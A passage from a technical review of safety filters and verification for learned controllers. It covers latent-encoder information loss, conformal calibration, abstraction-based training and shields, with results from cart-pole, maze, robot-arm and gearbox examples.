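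For linear systems, an engineer can test an encoder before training any policy by finding the directions of motion that grow over time but never affect the latent. If safety doesn't depend on any of these directions, the fiber defect is finite; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes that the part of the state visible in the latent stays bounded, and it excludes borderline directions that neither grow nor shrink.

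A cart-pole encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity has such a borderline direction, since the cart can drift without affecting the pole. In one run, the cart started at rest in the middle of a track that extended 2 metres to each side. In another, it started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving outward at 0.5 metres per second. The pole started in the same position both times, so the latents and the motor commands were identical. The carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

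Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders that compress the cart-pole state into two numbers. Half of them had an extra loss term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The resulting controllers hardly differed in behavior between the two groups, and 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track. But the estimated fiber defect had a median of 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for those with the extra loss, on a scale where safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends. A defect of 0.8 means that a cart in the middle and one about 1.6 metres out can have nearly the same latent. The latent model's error did not reflect this difference, since it was lower on average for the plain encoders (0.96) than for the others (1.29).

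After subtracting both margins, the team had a usable safe region for none of the 29 plain encoders that kept the cart on the track, and for 29 of the 30 others. The second count depends on α, which the designer chooses, and was 3 with α = 1 and 29 with α = 4. The plain encoders' count was zero at every value tested. These results are estimates from recorded runs, not certificates. The encoders also received the true physical state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

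### Overlap: the safe actions a filter has to refuse

The fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety, but robot logs usually contain only observations, actions and whether something went wrong. With a yes-or-no safety label, the defect is either 0 or 1, and a single mixed fiber makes it 1, so we can't use it to rank encoders. A latent is also a vector of continuous numbers, so two logged moments almost never have exactly the same latent.

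Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. Each logged transition is either safe or a hazard. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
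| C | 20 | 19 |

Cells B and C contain hazards and hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell can refuse while accepting no logged hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. It refuses the fewest safe transitions when it refuses only those cells. Accepting no logged hazard is a strict requirement. In the example, the single hazard in cell B forces the filter to refuse 30 safe transitions, and a filter allowed to miss 1 hazard in 20 would refuse 20 safe transitions instead of 50.

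Overlap depends on cell size. It would be zero for any encoder if each cell held only one transition, and 1 if a single cell held them all. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it means little by itself. It also isn't a lower bound for a filter that uses the exact latent, because such a filter can make different decisions within a cell.

### Conformal calibration

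In practice, filters usually compute a danger score for each action and refuse it if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing the threshold. The designer collects n hazards not used in training, computes their scores and chooses an acceptable miss rate δ. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the hazards' scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new hazard and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The filter misses the new hazard only if its score is among the k lowest. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ. With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, k is 11, so the miss rate is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. The same bound holds for a poor score, but the filter then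 usually refuses more safe actions.

This differs from a proof of the kind a model checker provides. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, contrast exhaustive verification, which covers all possible behaviors, with statistical verification, which covers all but a fraction δ of them. They favor conformal prediction because exhaustive methods rarely scale to systems with learned components. The guarantee is weaker in several ways:

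- It is an average over calibration sets as well as new hazards. With one particular set of 598 hazards, the true miss rate will usually be somewhere between 1% and 3%.
- It holds only while new hazards resemble the old ones. A new lighting condition or a new policy can break exchangeability.
- Small values of δ need a lot of data. To reach the gearbox's limit of 1 in 100,000, a designer would need at least 99,999 recorded hazards.
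- It limits the miss rate over all hazards together, so the rate for one rare kind can be much higher.

A barrier theorem guarantees its conclusion when its conditions hold, but if someone estimates γ or the fiber defect from samples, the conclusion is only as certain as the estimate.

### Three ways to use safety labels, compared in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used overlap and conformal calibration to compare three designs of a latent safety filter. In their simulated task, a planner pushes a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze, with a block in a random place in each episode. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, but only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes. The team labeled an action a hazard if the ball hit the block or a wall before it had finished braking from the last push. The data came from 3,000 episodes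 of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

In the first design, the filter uses the latent of the planner's world model, which the team trained without safety labels. The second adds a loss for predicting the labels to the world model's training, to encourage the planner's encoder to keep safety information. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the safety labels for the filter to use. All three designs used the same planner, and the team calibrated every filter to δ = 0.02.

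| | Planner's latent | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Reachable goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Episodes ending in a wall contact | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
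| Episodes ending in a block contact | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, as expected from the calibration, but the one with the separate encoder blocked about half as many safe actions as the others. The planner reached 72% of the reachable goals both with that filter and with no filter, but without a filter, 37% of episodes ended in a wall contact and 11% in a block contact. The filter with the separate encoder prevented most of these contacts, though it allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters, which often stopped the ball before it made any progress.

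The row for hazards due to the block shows how an average can hide a high miss rate for one type of hazard. The filter on the planner's latent met its 2% bound overall but missed 15.3% of the hazards that only the block caused. It still met the bound because it missed wall hazards less often, as they were easier to detect from the ball's position.

To test directly whether each latent encoded the block's position, the team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter got both scenes right in 10% of pairs when labels were added to the world model's training, and in 86% when it used the separate encoder. The planner's world model had used endpoint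 inverse dynamics, the loss that Toso and colleagues proposed for keeping unstable modes. That loss favors what the actions can move, which does not include the block.

The ranking held at other resolutions. With half as many latent cells, the overlap was 0.97–1.00 for the planner's latent and 0.52–0.54 for the separate encoder. With twice as many, it was 0.84–0.86 and 0.37. But architecture may explain part of the separate encoder's advantage, because it was a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, while the other two designs used a vision transformer with 192. The team also trained the separate encoder three times and the other two encoders only once each. The added label loss had a weight of one, and a heavier weight might have preserved more safety information. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

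Unnecessary refusals can come from the classifier or its training as well as from lost information. When the team gave the same kind of classifier the full simulator state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder. The full state contains everything the filter needs, so lost information can't explain these refusals.

The bound also applies only to individual random actions like those in the logs, not to the actions a planner proposes or to sequences of actions. If a planner proposed hazards as often as they occurred among the random actions, about 0.168 × 0.02 = 0.34% of its actions would be accepted hazards. Over 60 independent actions, the risk of at least one accepted hazard would be about 18%.

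### Information that the sensors did not provide

A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder drops, but only if the observation contains it. *Towards Safe World Models* uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where a model's internal state fails to distinguish situations that matter. It lists three possible causes: the observation is insufficient, the model compresses away an important feature, or the model fails to combine information over time.

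*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies insufficient observations with a real robot arm and distinguishes two problems. An estimation gap occurs when the observation does not reveal whether the system is violating the safety requirement now. A prediction gap occurs when the observation reveals a failure that has happened but not one that is about to happen.

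In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A filter that used only a color camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also used an infrared camera lifted it every time.

Kim and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the safety label. As a share of the total uncertainty, the reduction was 0.221 for the color camera and 0.801 for the infrared camera. Accuracy understates this difference, since a simple classifier was right 87% of the time with color images and 97% with infrared. The mutual information values are lower bounds that depend on a linear classifier, so a low value can also mean that the information is present in a form the classifier can't use.

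The team then trained a world model that received only color images but had to predict the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information was 0.15, no better than before, because the training could not add temperature information to a color image. The filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model had learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, even though it could not infer the wax's temperature.

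The prediction gap appeared in a task that involved pouring from an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The color camera's images show a spill clearly and accounted for 0.962 of the uncertainty about whether one had happened, but they don't show whether the bottle is full. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the color-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

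After calibration to a target miss rate of 12%, both filters let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. But calibration did not supply the information that the color-only filter lacked. To reach that miss rate, the color-only filter had to intervene whenever the predicted spill probability reached 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch. As a result, it let the robot pour from an empty bottle in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% with touch.

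World models for driving have a similar problem predicting accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested three of them on recorded scenes that ended in a collision. Each model received the current observation and the car's recorded path, but not the future movements of other road users. The models rarely predicted the collision and usually continued the scene as if nothing had happened, so a planner that used them could not distinguish a dangerous path from a cautious one.

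### Correcting for uncertainty while the robot is running

Some filters are designed to compensate for a flawed model during operation. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares the latent that the world model predicted for each step with the latent that the encoder computes from the new observation. It uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent, finds the least safe latent within that radius, and bases its decision on that latent. The radius grows when errors exceed it, up to a maximum that the designers set by conformal calibration, and shrinks when they don't.

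In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing filter, which measures disagreement among several copies of the model, missed the problem because all the copies made the same mistake. Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away from the obstacle when the prediction error rose sharply. They also ran 480 trials on recorded movements of a robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

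Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The limit is loose over short runs. With the settings from their simulated robot arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run, and it holds with only 95% probability. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may no longer be true once the filter intervenes.

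Prediction error also can't reveal information that the latent leaves out entirely. In the counterexample with the hidden x₂, the error is zero both before and after the system fails, so this filter would not become more conservative.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) deals with uncertainty about the state itself. The method encodes a set containing every state the robot might be in, rather than a single estimate, and uses the worst value of the certificate over that set. In simulation, a quadrotor carried a hanging load through a gate. It got through without a collision in one of five attempts with a single estimate, two with a fixed safety margin, and all five with the set. In 4.1% of individual checks, the single estimate passed as safe but the set did not. The fixed margin did poorly because the margin needed varied by up to a factor of 12 between safety constraints. Better sensors would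 shrink these sets but, as Mootz and colleagues point out, not a fiber, which depends on the encoder.

### Separating missing information from poor decisions

The classifier that refused many safe actions despite having the full maze state shows that a filter can do badly for reasons unrelated to its latent. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) separates errors caused by the representation from errors with other causes in language models. It studies a controller that decides whether the model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller receives a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the language model's internal activations using features of which only a few are active at a time. In the main tests, the controller receives two on-or-off features and the text of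 the applicable policy.

An input is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller that uses it does as well on average as one that knows the full situation. Two requests from the study had the same policy and the same two features, both off. Human raters assessed the responses, and a lower loss is better:

| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate help with an acknowledgment, a meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
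| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A controller that can tell the two requests apart helps with the legitimate one and refuses the other, for an average loss of 0.05. If both requests produce the same input, the controller has to treat them alike, and the best it can do is refuse both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The difference of 0.2625 is the information gap, which training cannot reduce while the input stays the same.

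Li and Shen measure two other gaps. The accessibility gap is the extra loss from allowing only certain kinds of decision rule, such as linear ones. The fitting gap is the extra loss because training did not find the best rule of that kind. For 16 features from one layer of the language model Qwen2.5, the three add up as follows:

| Controller | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Best with the full situation | 0.338 | |
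| Best with the 16 features | 0.398 | 0.060 (information) |
| Best rule of the allowed kind | 0.444 | 0.047 (accessibility) |
| Rule found by training | 0.466 | 0.022 (fitting) |

Here, slightly less than half of the extra loss comes from missing information. Allowing rules that combine pairs of features reduced the accessibility gap from 0.047 to 0.007. In a separate test, increasing the training set from 16 to 144 situations reduced the fitting gap from 0.130 to zero. Neither change affects the information gap.

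For another language model, SmolLM2, two human raters scored responses in 96 situations from policy areas that the team had not used to select features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the information gap with two features and the policy text was 0.1166 for one autoencoder and 0.1082 for another. In a different sample of 80 situations, which included areas used for selection, the gaps were 0.0345 and 0.0353. The loss combines safety with usefulness, accuracy and other qualities, so these figures are not probabilities of a dangerous response.

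The obstacle was that the selected features grouped the situations in the wrong way, not that there were too few of them. Two on/off signals can represent three possible decisions, so a custom encoder could transmit the right one.

Li and Shen also show that checking situations two at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three situations share an input. Asking and helping are both acceptable in the first, asking and refusing in the second, and refusing and helping in the third. Each pair of situations shares an acceptable decision, but no decision is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen prove that with m possible decisions, every conflict contains a group of at most m situations that already conflict. A safety filter that only accepts or refuses has two possible decisions, so checking pairs is enough. Li and Shen built an example of the three-way conflict, but their one candidate from natural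 language was not confirmed when they retested it.

All these gaps concern a fixed table of scored responses. Many of the information gaps fell to zero as the team gave the controller more features, up to 64. This may be partly because fewer situations share the same input when there are more features, just as smaller cells reduce the overlap. The controller can then look up the best decision for each situation in the table, but that gives no assurance about requests outside it.

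## Training the policy on the abstraction that will be checked

One remedy is to give the learner and the verifier the same states. Pathak and colleagues did this for the iCub robot with hand-designed states. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does it for neural networks by giving the network only the information in the verifier's states. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) adds a loop that adjusts those states whenever the check fails.

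### From boxes to a checked policy

The method first divides the range of each state variable into equal intervals. Each abstract state is a box made of one interval per variable. In the mountain car task, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 might be in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives those four limits instead of the two exact values, so the action is the same everywhere in the box, but its effect and the reward still depend on the car's exact state. The network needs twice as many inputs, but standard learning algorithms otherwise work unchanged.

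After training, the program turns the policy into a finite transition system. For each box, it runs the network once to get the action, calculates the range of possible next values for each variable, and adds a transition to every box that these ranges touch. It starts from the boxes that contain the initial states and continues until it finds no new boxes.

Suppose the action in the box above is a push of 0.001. With position p and velocity v, the next position is p + v and the next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p). The next position is between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity is between −0.0015 and about 0.0189. On a regular grid, this range touches four boxes.

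A model checker then determines whether the boxes satisfy a temporal logic formula, such as "on every path, the car eventually reaches the hilltop". The abstraction is sound because a box satisfies a basic statement only if every state in it does, and the transitions cover everything the car can do.

This depends on calculating the ranges correctly. For the same example, *Trainify* gives a velocity range of −0.0035 to 0.0165, which omits some velocities that its own equation produces. The Trainify tool finds the limits with a general numerical optimizer, which can miss the true maximum when the equations are more complicated. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) presents its successor, BBReach, which instead uses polynomial approximations with a guaranteed error bound.

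### Why one action per box makes the check easier

Bacci and Parker had to search a trained network for regions in which it takes a single action. When the policy is trained on the abstraction, these regions are known before training starts, and the verifier doesn't need to analyze the network.

A small example shows the second advantage. Suppose the next state is x + a, where x is between 1 and 2, and an ordinary network has learned the action a = −x/2. The next state is x/2, which is between 0.5 and 1. A verifier that bounds the network's output separately from x gives only a range of −1 to −0.5 for a, so it puts the next state between 0 and 1.5. Better verifiers preserve part of the link between x and a, but their errors can still build up. In a two-variable example that Tian and colleagues ran with the tool Polar, the error term for the network's action grew from ±0.98 at the third step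 to ±4.47 at the fourth.

If the network has to choose one action for the whole box, say −0.75, the next state is between 0.25 and 1.25, and the verifier can calculate this range exactly. But the range is wider than the 0.5 to 1 that the ordinary policy achieves, because a policy that can't tell where in the box the system is can't bring different states closer together. Using one action per box therefore makes the check easier partly by making the control less precise.

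The size of the network hardly affects how long the check takes. On a cruise control task with six state variables, BBReach took about 15 seconds both for a network with three layers of 20 units and for one with four layers of 100. Verisig 2.0, which analyzes the network itself, took 113 and 2,617 seconds for networks of the same sizes trained without boxes. Tian and colleagues verified all 28 of their policies, on seven tasks with two to six variables. To limit the number of boxes, BBReach merges neighboring ones during the check, which adds some unreachable states but omits no reachable ones.

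### Refining the boxes and training again

*Trainify* starts with large boxes. If the check fails, it splits the boxes where the property is violated, trains the policy on the finer boxes, and checks again.

Suppose the gearbox policy shifts down in bin 8. The check fails because a downshift there can take the engine over 6,000 RPM, so the program halves the bin at 4,250 RPM. A downshift is always safe in the lower half but breaks the limit at most engine speeds in the upper half, so penalties will probably teach the policy to stay in gear there. If they do, the check succeeds. The policy loses some safe downshifts between 4,250 and 4,285 RPM, but the program doesn't have to find the exact boundary, because the policy adapts to the bins.

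The counterexample changes only the boxes, not the reward. If the reward didn't penalize over-revving, the software might shift down in every piece of the bin, and the program could keep splitting the pieces above 4,286 RPM forever.

The loop may also never end if it splits the wrong variables. Halving a box along all n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, so *Trainify* splits only along the variables that the property mentions. Suppose the property is that a car's distance to an obstacle never reaches zero, and the car brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. A box with distances around 25 metres and speeds from 10 to 20 m/s therefore contains cars that can stop in time and cars that can't. The property doesn't mention speed, so *Trainify* splits only the distance, and each piece still contains both kinds of car however narrow it is.

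*Trainify* does not prove that the loop must end. Retraining can change the policy everywhere, including in boxes that had passed. The program also doesn't test whether a counterexample is a false alarm, because the exact starting state that led to a box can't be recovered from the box. Jin and colleagues accept the extra rounds this causes and say that the finer boxes improve the policy's performance. A more basic limit is that no method can always finish with the right answer. As Tian and colleagues note, it is undecidable in general whether such a system can reach a given state, even for hand-programmed controllers.

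### Is the performance comparable?

*Trainify* compares policies trained on boxes with policies trained on exact states. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems that must reach a target region, and in Tora a rotating arm stabilizes a cart on a spring. Returns are averages over 100 episodes, and higher is better. The times are for one property per task, and the times for boxes are averages per round of the loop.

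| Task and hidden layers | Return, boxes | Return, exact states | Check, boxes (seconds) | Verisig 2.0, exact states (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 × 16 | −112 | −116 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car, 2 × 200 | −110 | −111 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| Pendulum, 3 × 128 | −131 | −133 | 1.2 | not supported |
| Cart-pole, 3 × 64 | 500 | 500 | 3,266 | not supported |
| B1, 2 × 20 | −120 | −120 | 89.0 | 4.6 |
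| B1, 2 × 100 | −117 | −118 | 66 | 28.2 |
| B2, 2 × 20 | −29 | −26 | 1.2 | undecided |
| B2, 2 × 100 | −27 | −24 | 1.3 | undecided |
| Tora, 3 × 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora, 3 × 200 | 50 | 50 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

The claim of comparable performance holds for most of these tasks, but on B2 the policies trained on boxes did about 12% worse. The paper calls this difference almost negligible and attributes it to floating-point errors, but the difference is too large for that explanation to be convincing.

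The returns also don't reflect differences in safety and reliability. In simulation, the B2 policies trained on exact states had the higher returns, but they violated the target-reaching requirement 27 and 23 times. Both cart-pole policies scored 500, but the one trained on exact states violated its safety requirement 12 times. The policies trained on boxes had no violations, but only those policies came from a loop that continued until they passed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of boxes.

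None of these six tasks has more than four state variables. For the two tasks that have four, cart-pole and Tora, the safety property covered only a fixed number of steps.

The 2021 paper shows how small the boxes sometimes have to be. Jin and colleagues matched ordinary training on the mountain car with boxes 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity. About 25 billion such boxes cover the state space, so this abstraction discards very little. Larger boxes lowered the returns on the mountain car and the cart-pole but not on the pendulum. The checker has to visit only the boxes that the policy can reach:

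| Task | State variables | Boxes visited | Time | Check finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,100 | 2 seconds | yes |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | yes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 million (limit) | 4.1 hours | no |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 10 million (limit) | 6.0 hours | no |

The paper describes the last two properties as partially verified. For a safety property, that means the search found no violation before it stopped, which does not prove that the property holds. The completed checks also began from very small regions. The mountain car started at rest between positions −0.5001 and −0.5, on a track 1.8 units long.

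In a separate cart-pole experiment, the pole had to stay within about 0.209 radians of upright. The check reported violations with three box sizes and hit its limit with the smallest. It succeeded only after Jin and colleagues relaxed the requirement to 0.22 radians, taking 13 minutes with the larger of the two middle sizes and 8 minutes with the smaller. The smaller size was faster because the policy trained on it reached 350,000 boxes instead of 510,000, which shows that smaller boxes don't always mean a larger model.

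### Changing the policy without retraining it

Later work keeps one action per box but changes what happens after a failed check. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) trains a controller on a simulated battery and checks it with an abstraction of 166 states. When counterexamples appeared across the whole range of starting conditions, the team divided the starting voltages into four intervals and the temperatures into two, and trained a separate agent for each of the eight combinations.

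*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs a policy without retraining it. ReachECO changes the action in individual boxes and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged. When an action may lead to an unsafe state, the method looks for a safe alternative in the same box. If there is none because the mistake happened earlier, it goes back to earlier boxes. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, can't stop in time if it brakes at 5 m/s², so the method might find that the car should have braked at 45 metres. Different failures may require different actions in the same box, so a constraint solver looks for one set of actions that resolves them all.

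ReachECO provably ends if the numbers of boxes, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint solution whenever one exists. It returns either a policy that passes the check or "unknown". If it searches all actions, it finds a repair whenever the grid allows one that can be proved safe from its estimates of the dynamics. But it never gives the policy finer boxes, so in the gearbox it would replace the downshift in all of bin 8, including the part below 4,286 RPM, where shifting down is safe.

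On a cruise control task with two state variables, ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When ReachECO was given in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the policy, whereas fine-tuning the same kind of controller with the same information changed 97%. ReachECO still succeeded without that information, while none of the controllers fine-tuned with another method was completely safe even in simulation.

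The team also tested a car that had to avoid two obstacles. Its original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the check found a possible collision at the third step. Changing 39 boxes took 42 seconds and was enough for the controller to pass. Kresse and colleagues say the changes may have removed either rare dangers or false alarms.

### Finding the boundaries in the simulator's code

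All these methods start from a regular grid. *Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) instead gets its region boundaries from the program that simulates the environment. Its method, SymPar, uses symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and records the condition for taking each branch. SymPar does this for every action and intersects the resulting regions. Two states share a region only if the program follows the same path from both, whichever action the agent takes.

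SymPar would put a boundary at about 4,286 RPM, exactly where the verifier needs it, if the gearbox simulator contained the line "if 1.4 × RPM is above 6,000, subtract a penalty", but not otherwise. The number of regions depends on the program's branches, not on the size of the state space, so a navigation task had 51 regions whether the room was 10 by 10 or 1,000 by 1,000.

The team measured how well agents learned with these regions, with a regular grid, and with CAT-RL, which refines its regions during learning. For the four continuous tasks, the table gives the number of regions, then the percentages of training episodes that succeeded and failed. The remaining episodes ran out of time.

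| Task | SymPar | Regular grid | CAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 81: 89.1 / 10.9 | 81: 82.0 / 18.0 | 127: 34.0 / 66.0 |
| Mountain car | 70: 82.2 / 0 | 81: 59.4 / 0 | 16: 78.7 / 0 |
| Random walk | 184: 61.2 / 11.1 | 196: 6.5 / 5.1 | 52: 41.8 / 31.8 |
| Navigation | 51: 13.2 / 4.8 | 64: 0 / 0 | 100: 1.7 / 1.5 |

SymPar had the highest success rate on all four tasks. The braking car task is the clearest comparison, because SymPar and the grid had the same number of regions and differed only in where the boundaries were. SymPar did not always have the lowest failure rate, partly because agents on the grid often ran out of time before either succeeding or failing.

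These figures measure learning, and the team did not formally verify the resulting policies. Two states in one region follow the same path through the program but can still end up in different regions, and a verifier would have to include all of those regions. SymPar also analyzes only one step ahead. The cart-pole's equations contain no branches, so SymPar puts every state in a single region, and the agent can't balance the pole because it can't tell which way the pole is leaning. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore recommend the method for environments whose code has explicit branches.

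### Why images are harder

SymPar needs the simulator's source code, and the tools for checking boxes need equations or reliable bounds on how the state changes. Both papers by Jin and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and deterministic. In the 2022 talk *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang named high-dimensional and random systems as open problems. In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues still called scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge. Training is less of an obstacle, since controllers of their type have learned to control a simulated humanoid about as well as ordinary networks do.

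With camera images, the pixels would be the state variables. Splitting each pixel's brightness into just two intervals gives about 10¹²³³ boxes for a 64 by 64 grayscale image. A policy could still learn from the few boxes it visited, but the verifier would have to calculate, for every reachable box, which images can come next. The mountain car has an equation for its next position and velocity, but there is usually no equation for the next image, which also depends on things that the current image may not show. A box of similar images can also include very different physical situations, such as a scene with a thin obstacle and the same scene without it.

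Using boxes of latent vectors would solve only part of the problem. The policy would again take one action per box. But a latent world model's transitions usually don't meet the covering condition, so the verifier could not reliably find the next boxes.

A third option is to keep boxes of physical states and estimate the state from the image, as in the systems that Peper and colleagues verify. Estimation errors near a box's boundary would sometimes make the policy take the action meant for a neighboring box, so the verifier would also need a bound on those errors.

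## Restricting the learner with a separate checked model

The learner and the verifier can use different abstractions. With a shield, the learner can use any representation, including camera images or a latent, but it may take only the actions that the shield permits. The shield uses a second, much smaller model that contains only what matters for safety. In the gearbox, the software could keep learning from its 1,705 cells while a shield reads the unrounded engine speed and blocks any downshift above 4,285 RPM.

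### Building a shield

Suppose a car drives toward a wall along a row of cells. The safety model's two variables are the number of free cells ahead and the car's speed, which ranges from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes the speed by at most 1. It then moves forward at its new speed and crashes if that speed exceeds the number of free cells. The safety property is that the car never crashes.

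The next task is to find the states from which the car can stay safe forever. We start with all the states in which it has not crashed and remove those in which every action leads to a crash or to a state already removed. We repeat this until nothing changes:

- The first round removes speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one, because the car crashes at once even if it brakes.
- The second round removes speed 3 with two free cells. Braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells, which the first round removed.
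- The third round removes nothing, so the remaining states are the safe set.

The shield permits an action if it keeps the car in this set. At speed 2, the permitted actions are:

| Free cells ahead | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | brake |
| 3 to 5 | brake, hold |
| 6 or more | brake, hold, accelerate |

With two free cells, holding the speed does not cause a crash in that step but makes one unavoidable in the next. A filter that checked only the next state for a crash would allow this action.

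With up to 20 free cells, this model has 84 states. The learner's state may also include the fuel level, the route and the passenger's destination, but none of these makes the safety model larger. The shield can remove forbidden actions from the learner's options or replace a forbidden action after the learner proposes it. Either way, the learner chooses among the permitted actions by expected reward.

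Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) observe in *RECREG* that engineers often build the safety model from a pessimistic view of the environment. In their view, classical shields therefore suit only known environments or simple safety properties.

### Checking a coarse plan before learning

*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) uses a small model to check plans rather than single actions. A simulated robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects it. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average.

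The safety model represents each room or hall as one place and records which flags the robot has collected. It has 448 states, compared with 14,976 in the learner's environment. The team drew 10,000 abstract policies at random, each a set of rules for which room to enter next. They used the model checker PRISM to identify the 14 that met both PCTL requirements, then picked three and trained a learner under each. The learner could not enter a room that its abstract policy ruled out, but it still had to find the flags and the best place to cross each doorway.

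| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

Restricting the learner to policy C removed most of the search. The robot was safer and earned more reward than with the unrestricted learner, which did not find a better solution even after more than a billion episodes.

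However, the safety model can underestimate the risk of detection. A camera's chance of detecting the robot depends on where in the doorway the robot crosses. For one doorway, the chance is 0.18 in full view and 0.06 at the hidden edge, but the model uses only 0.06. Under the model, a robot that crosses this doorway twice avoids detection with probability 0.94², or about 0.88. If it crosses in full view both times, the true probability is 0.82², or about 0.67, which is below the required 0.75. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements are assured only if the learner finds an optimal policy, so the check does not cover training. To meet the covering condition, the model would also have to include the 0.18, and fewer plans would then pass.

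A second test used a requirement that is hard to express as a reward. A system gives voice prompts to a person with dementia who is washing their hands, and it calls a caregiver if the prompts don't help. The probability of a call had to be between 0.05 and 0.2, so that the caregiver came regularly but not too often. Of 10,000 random abstract policies, 786 met this requirement.

### Carrying a proof to the learner

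A safety model can also be a set of physical equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a proof about a car that follows another. Differential equations describe the cars' motion, and the controller may choose any action from a permitted set. The proof establishes that the cars never collide, however many times the controller acts. It uses formulas over real numbers, so it needs no grid, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks it.

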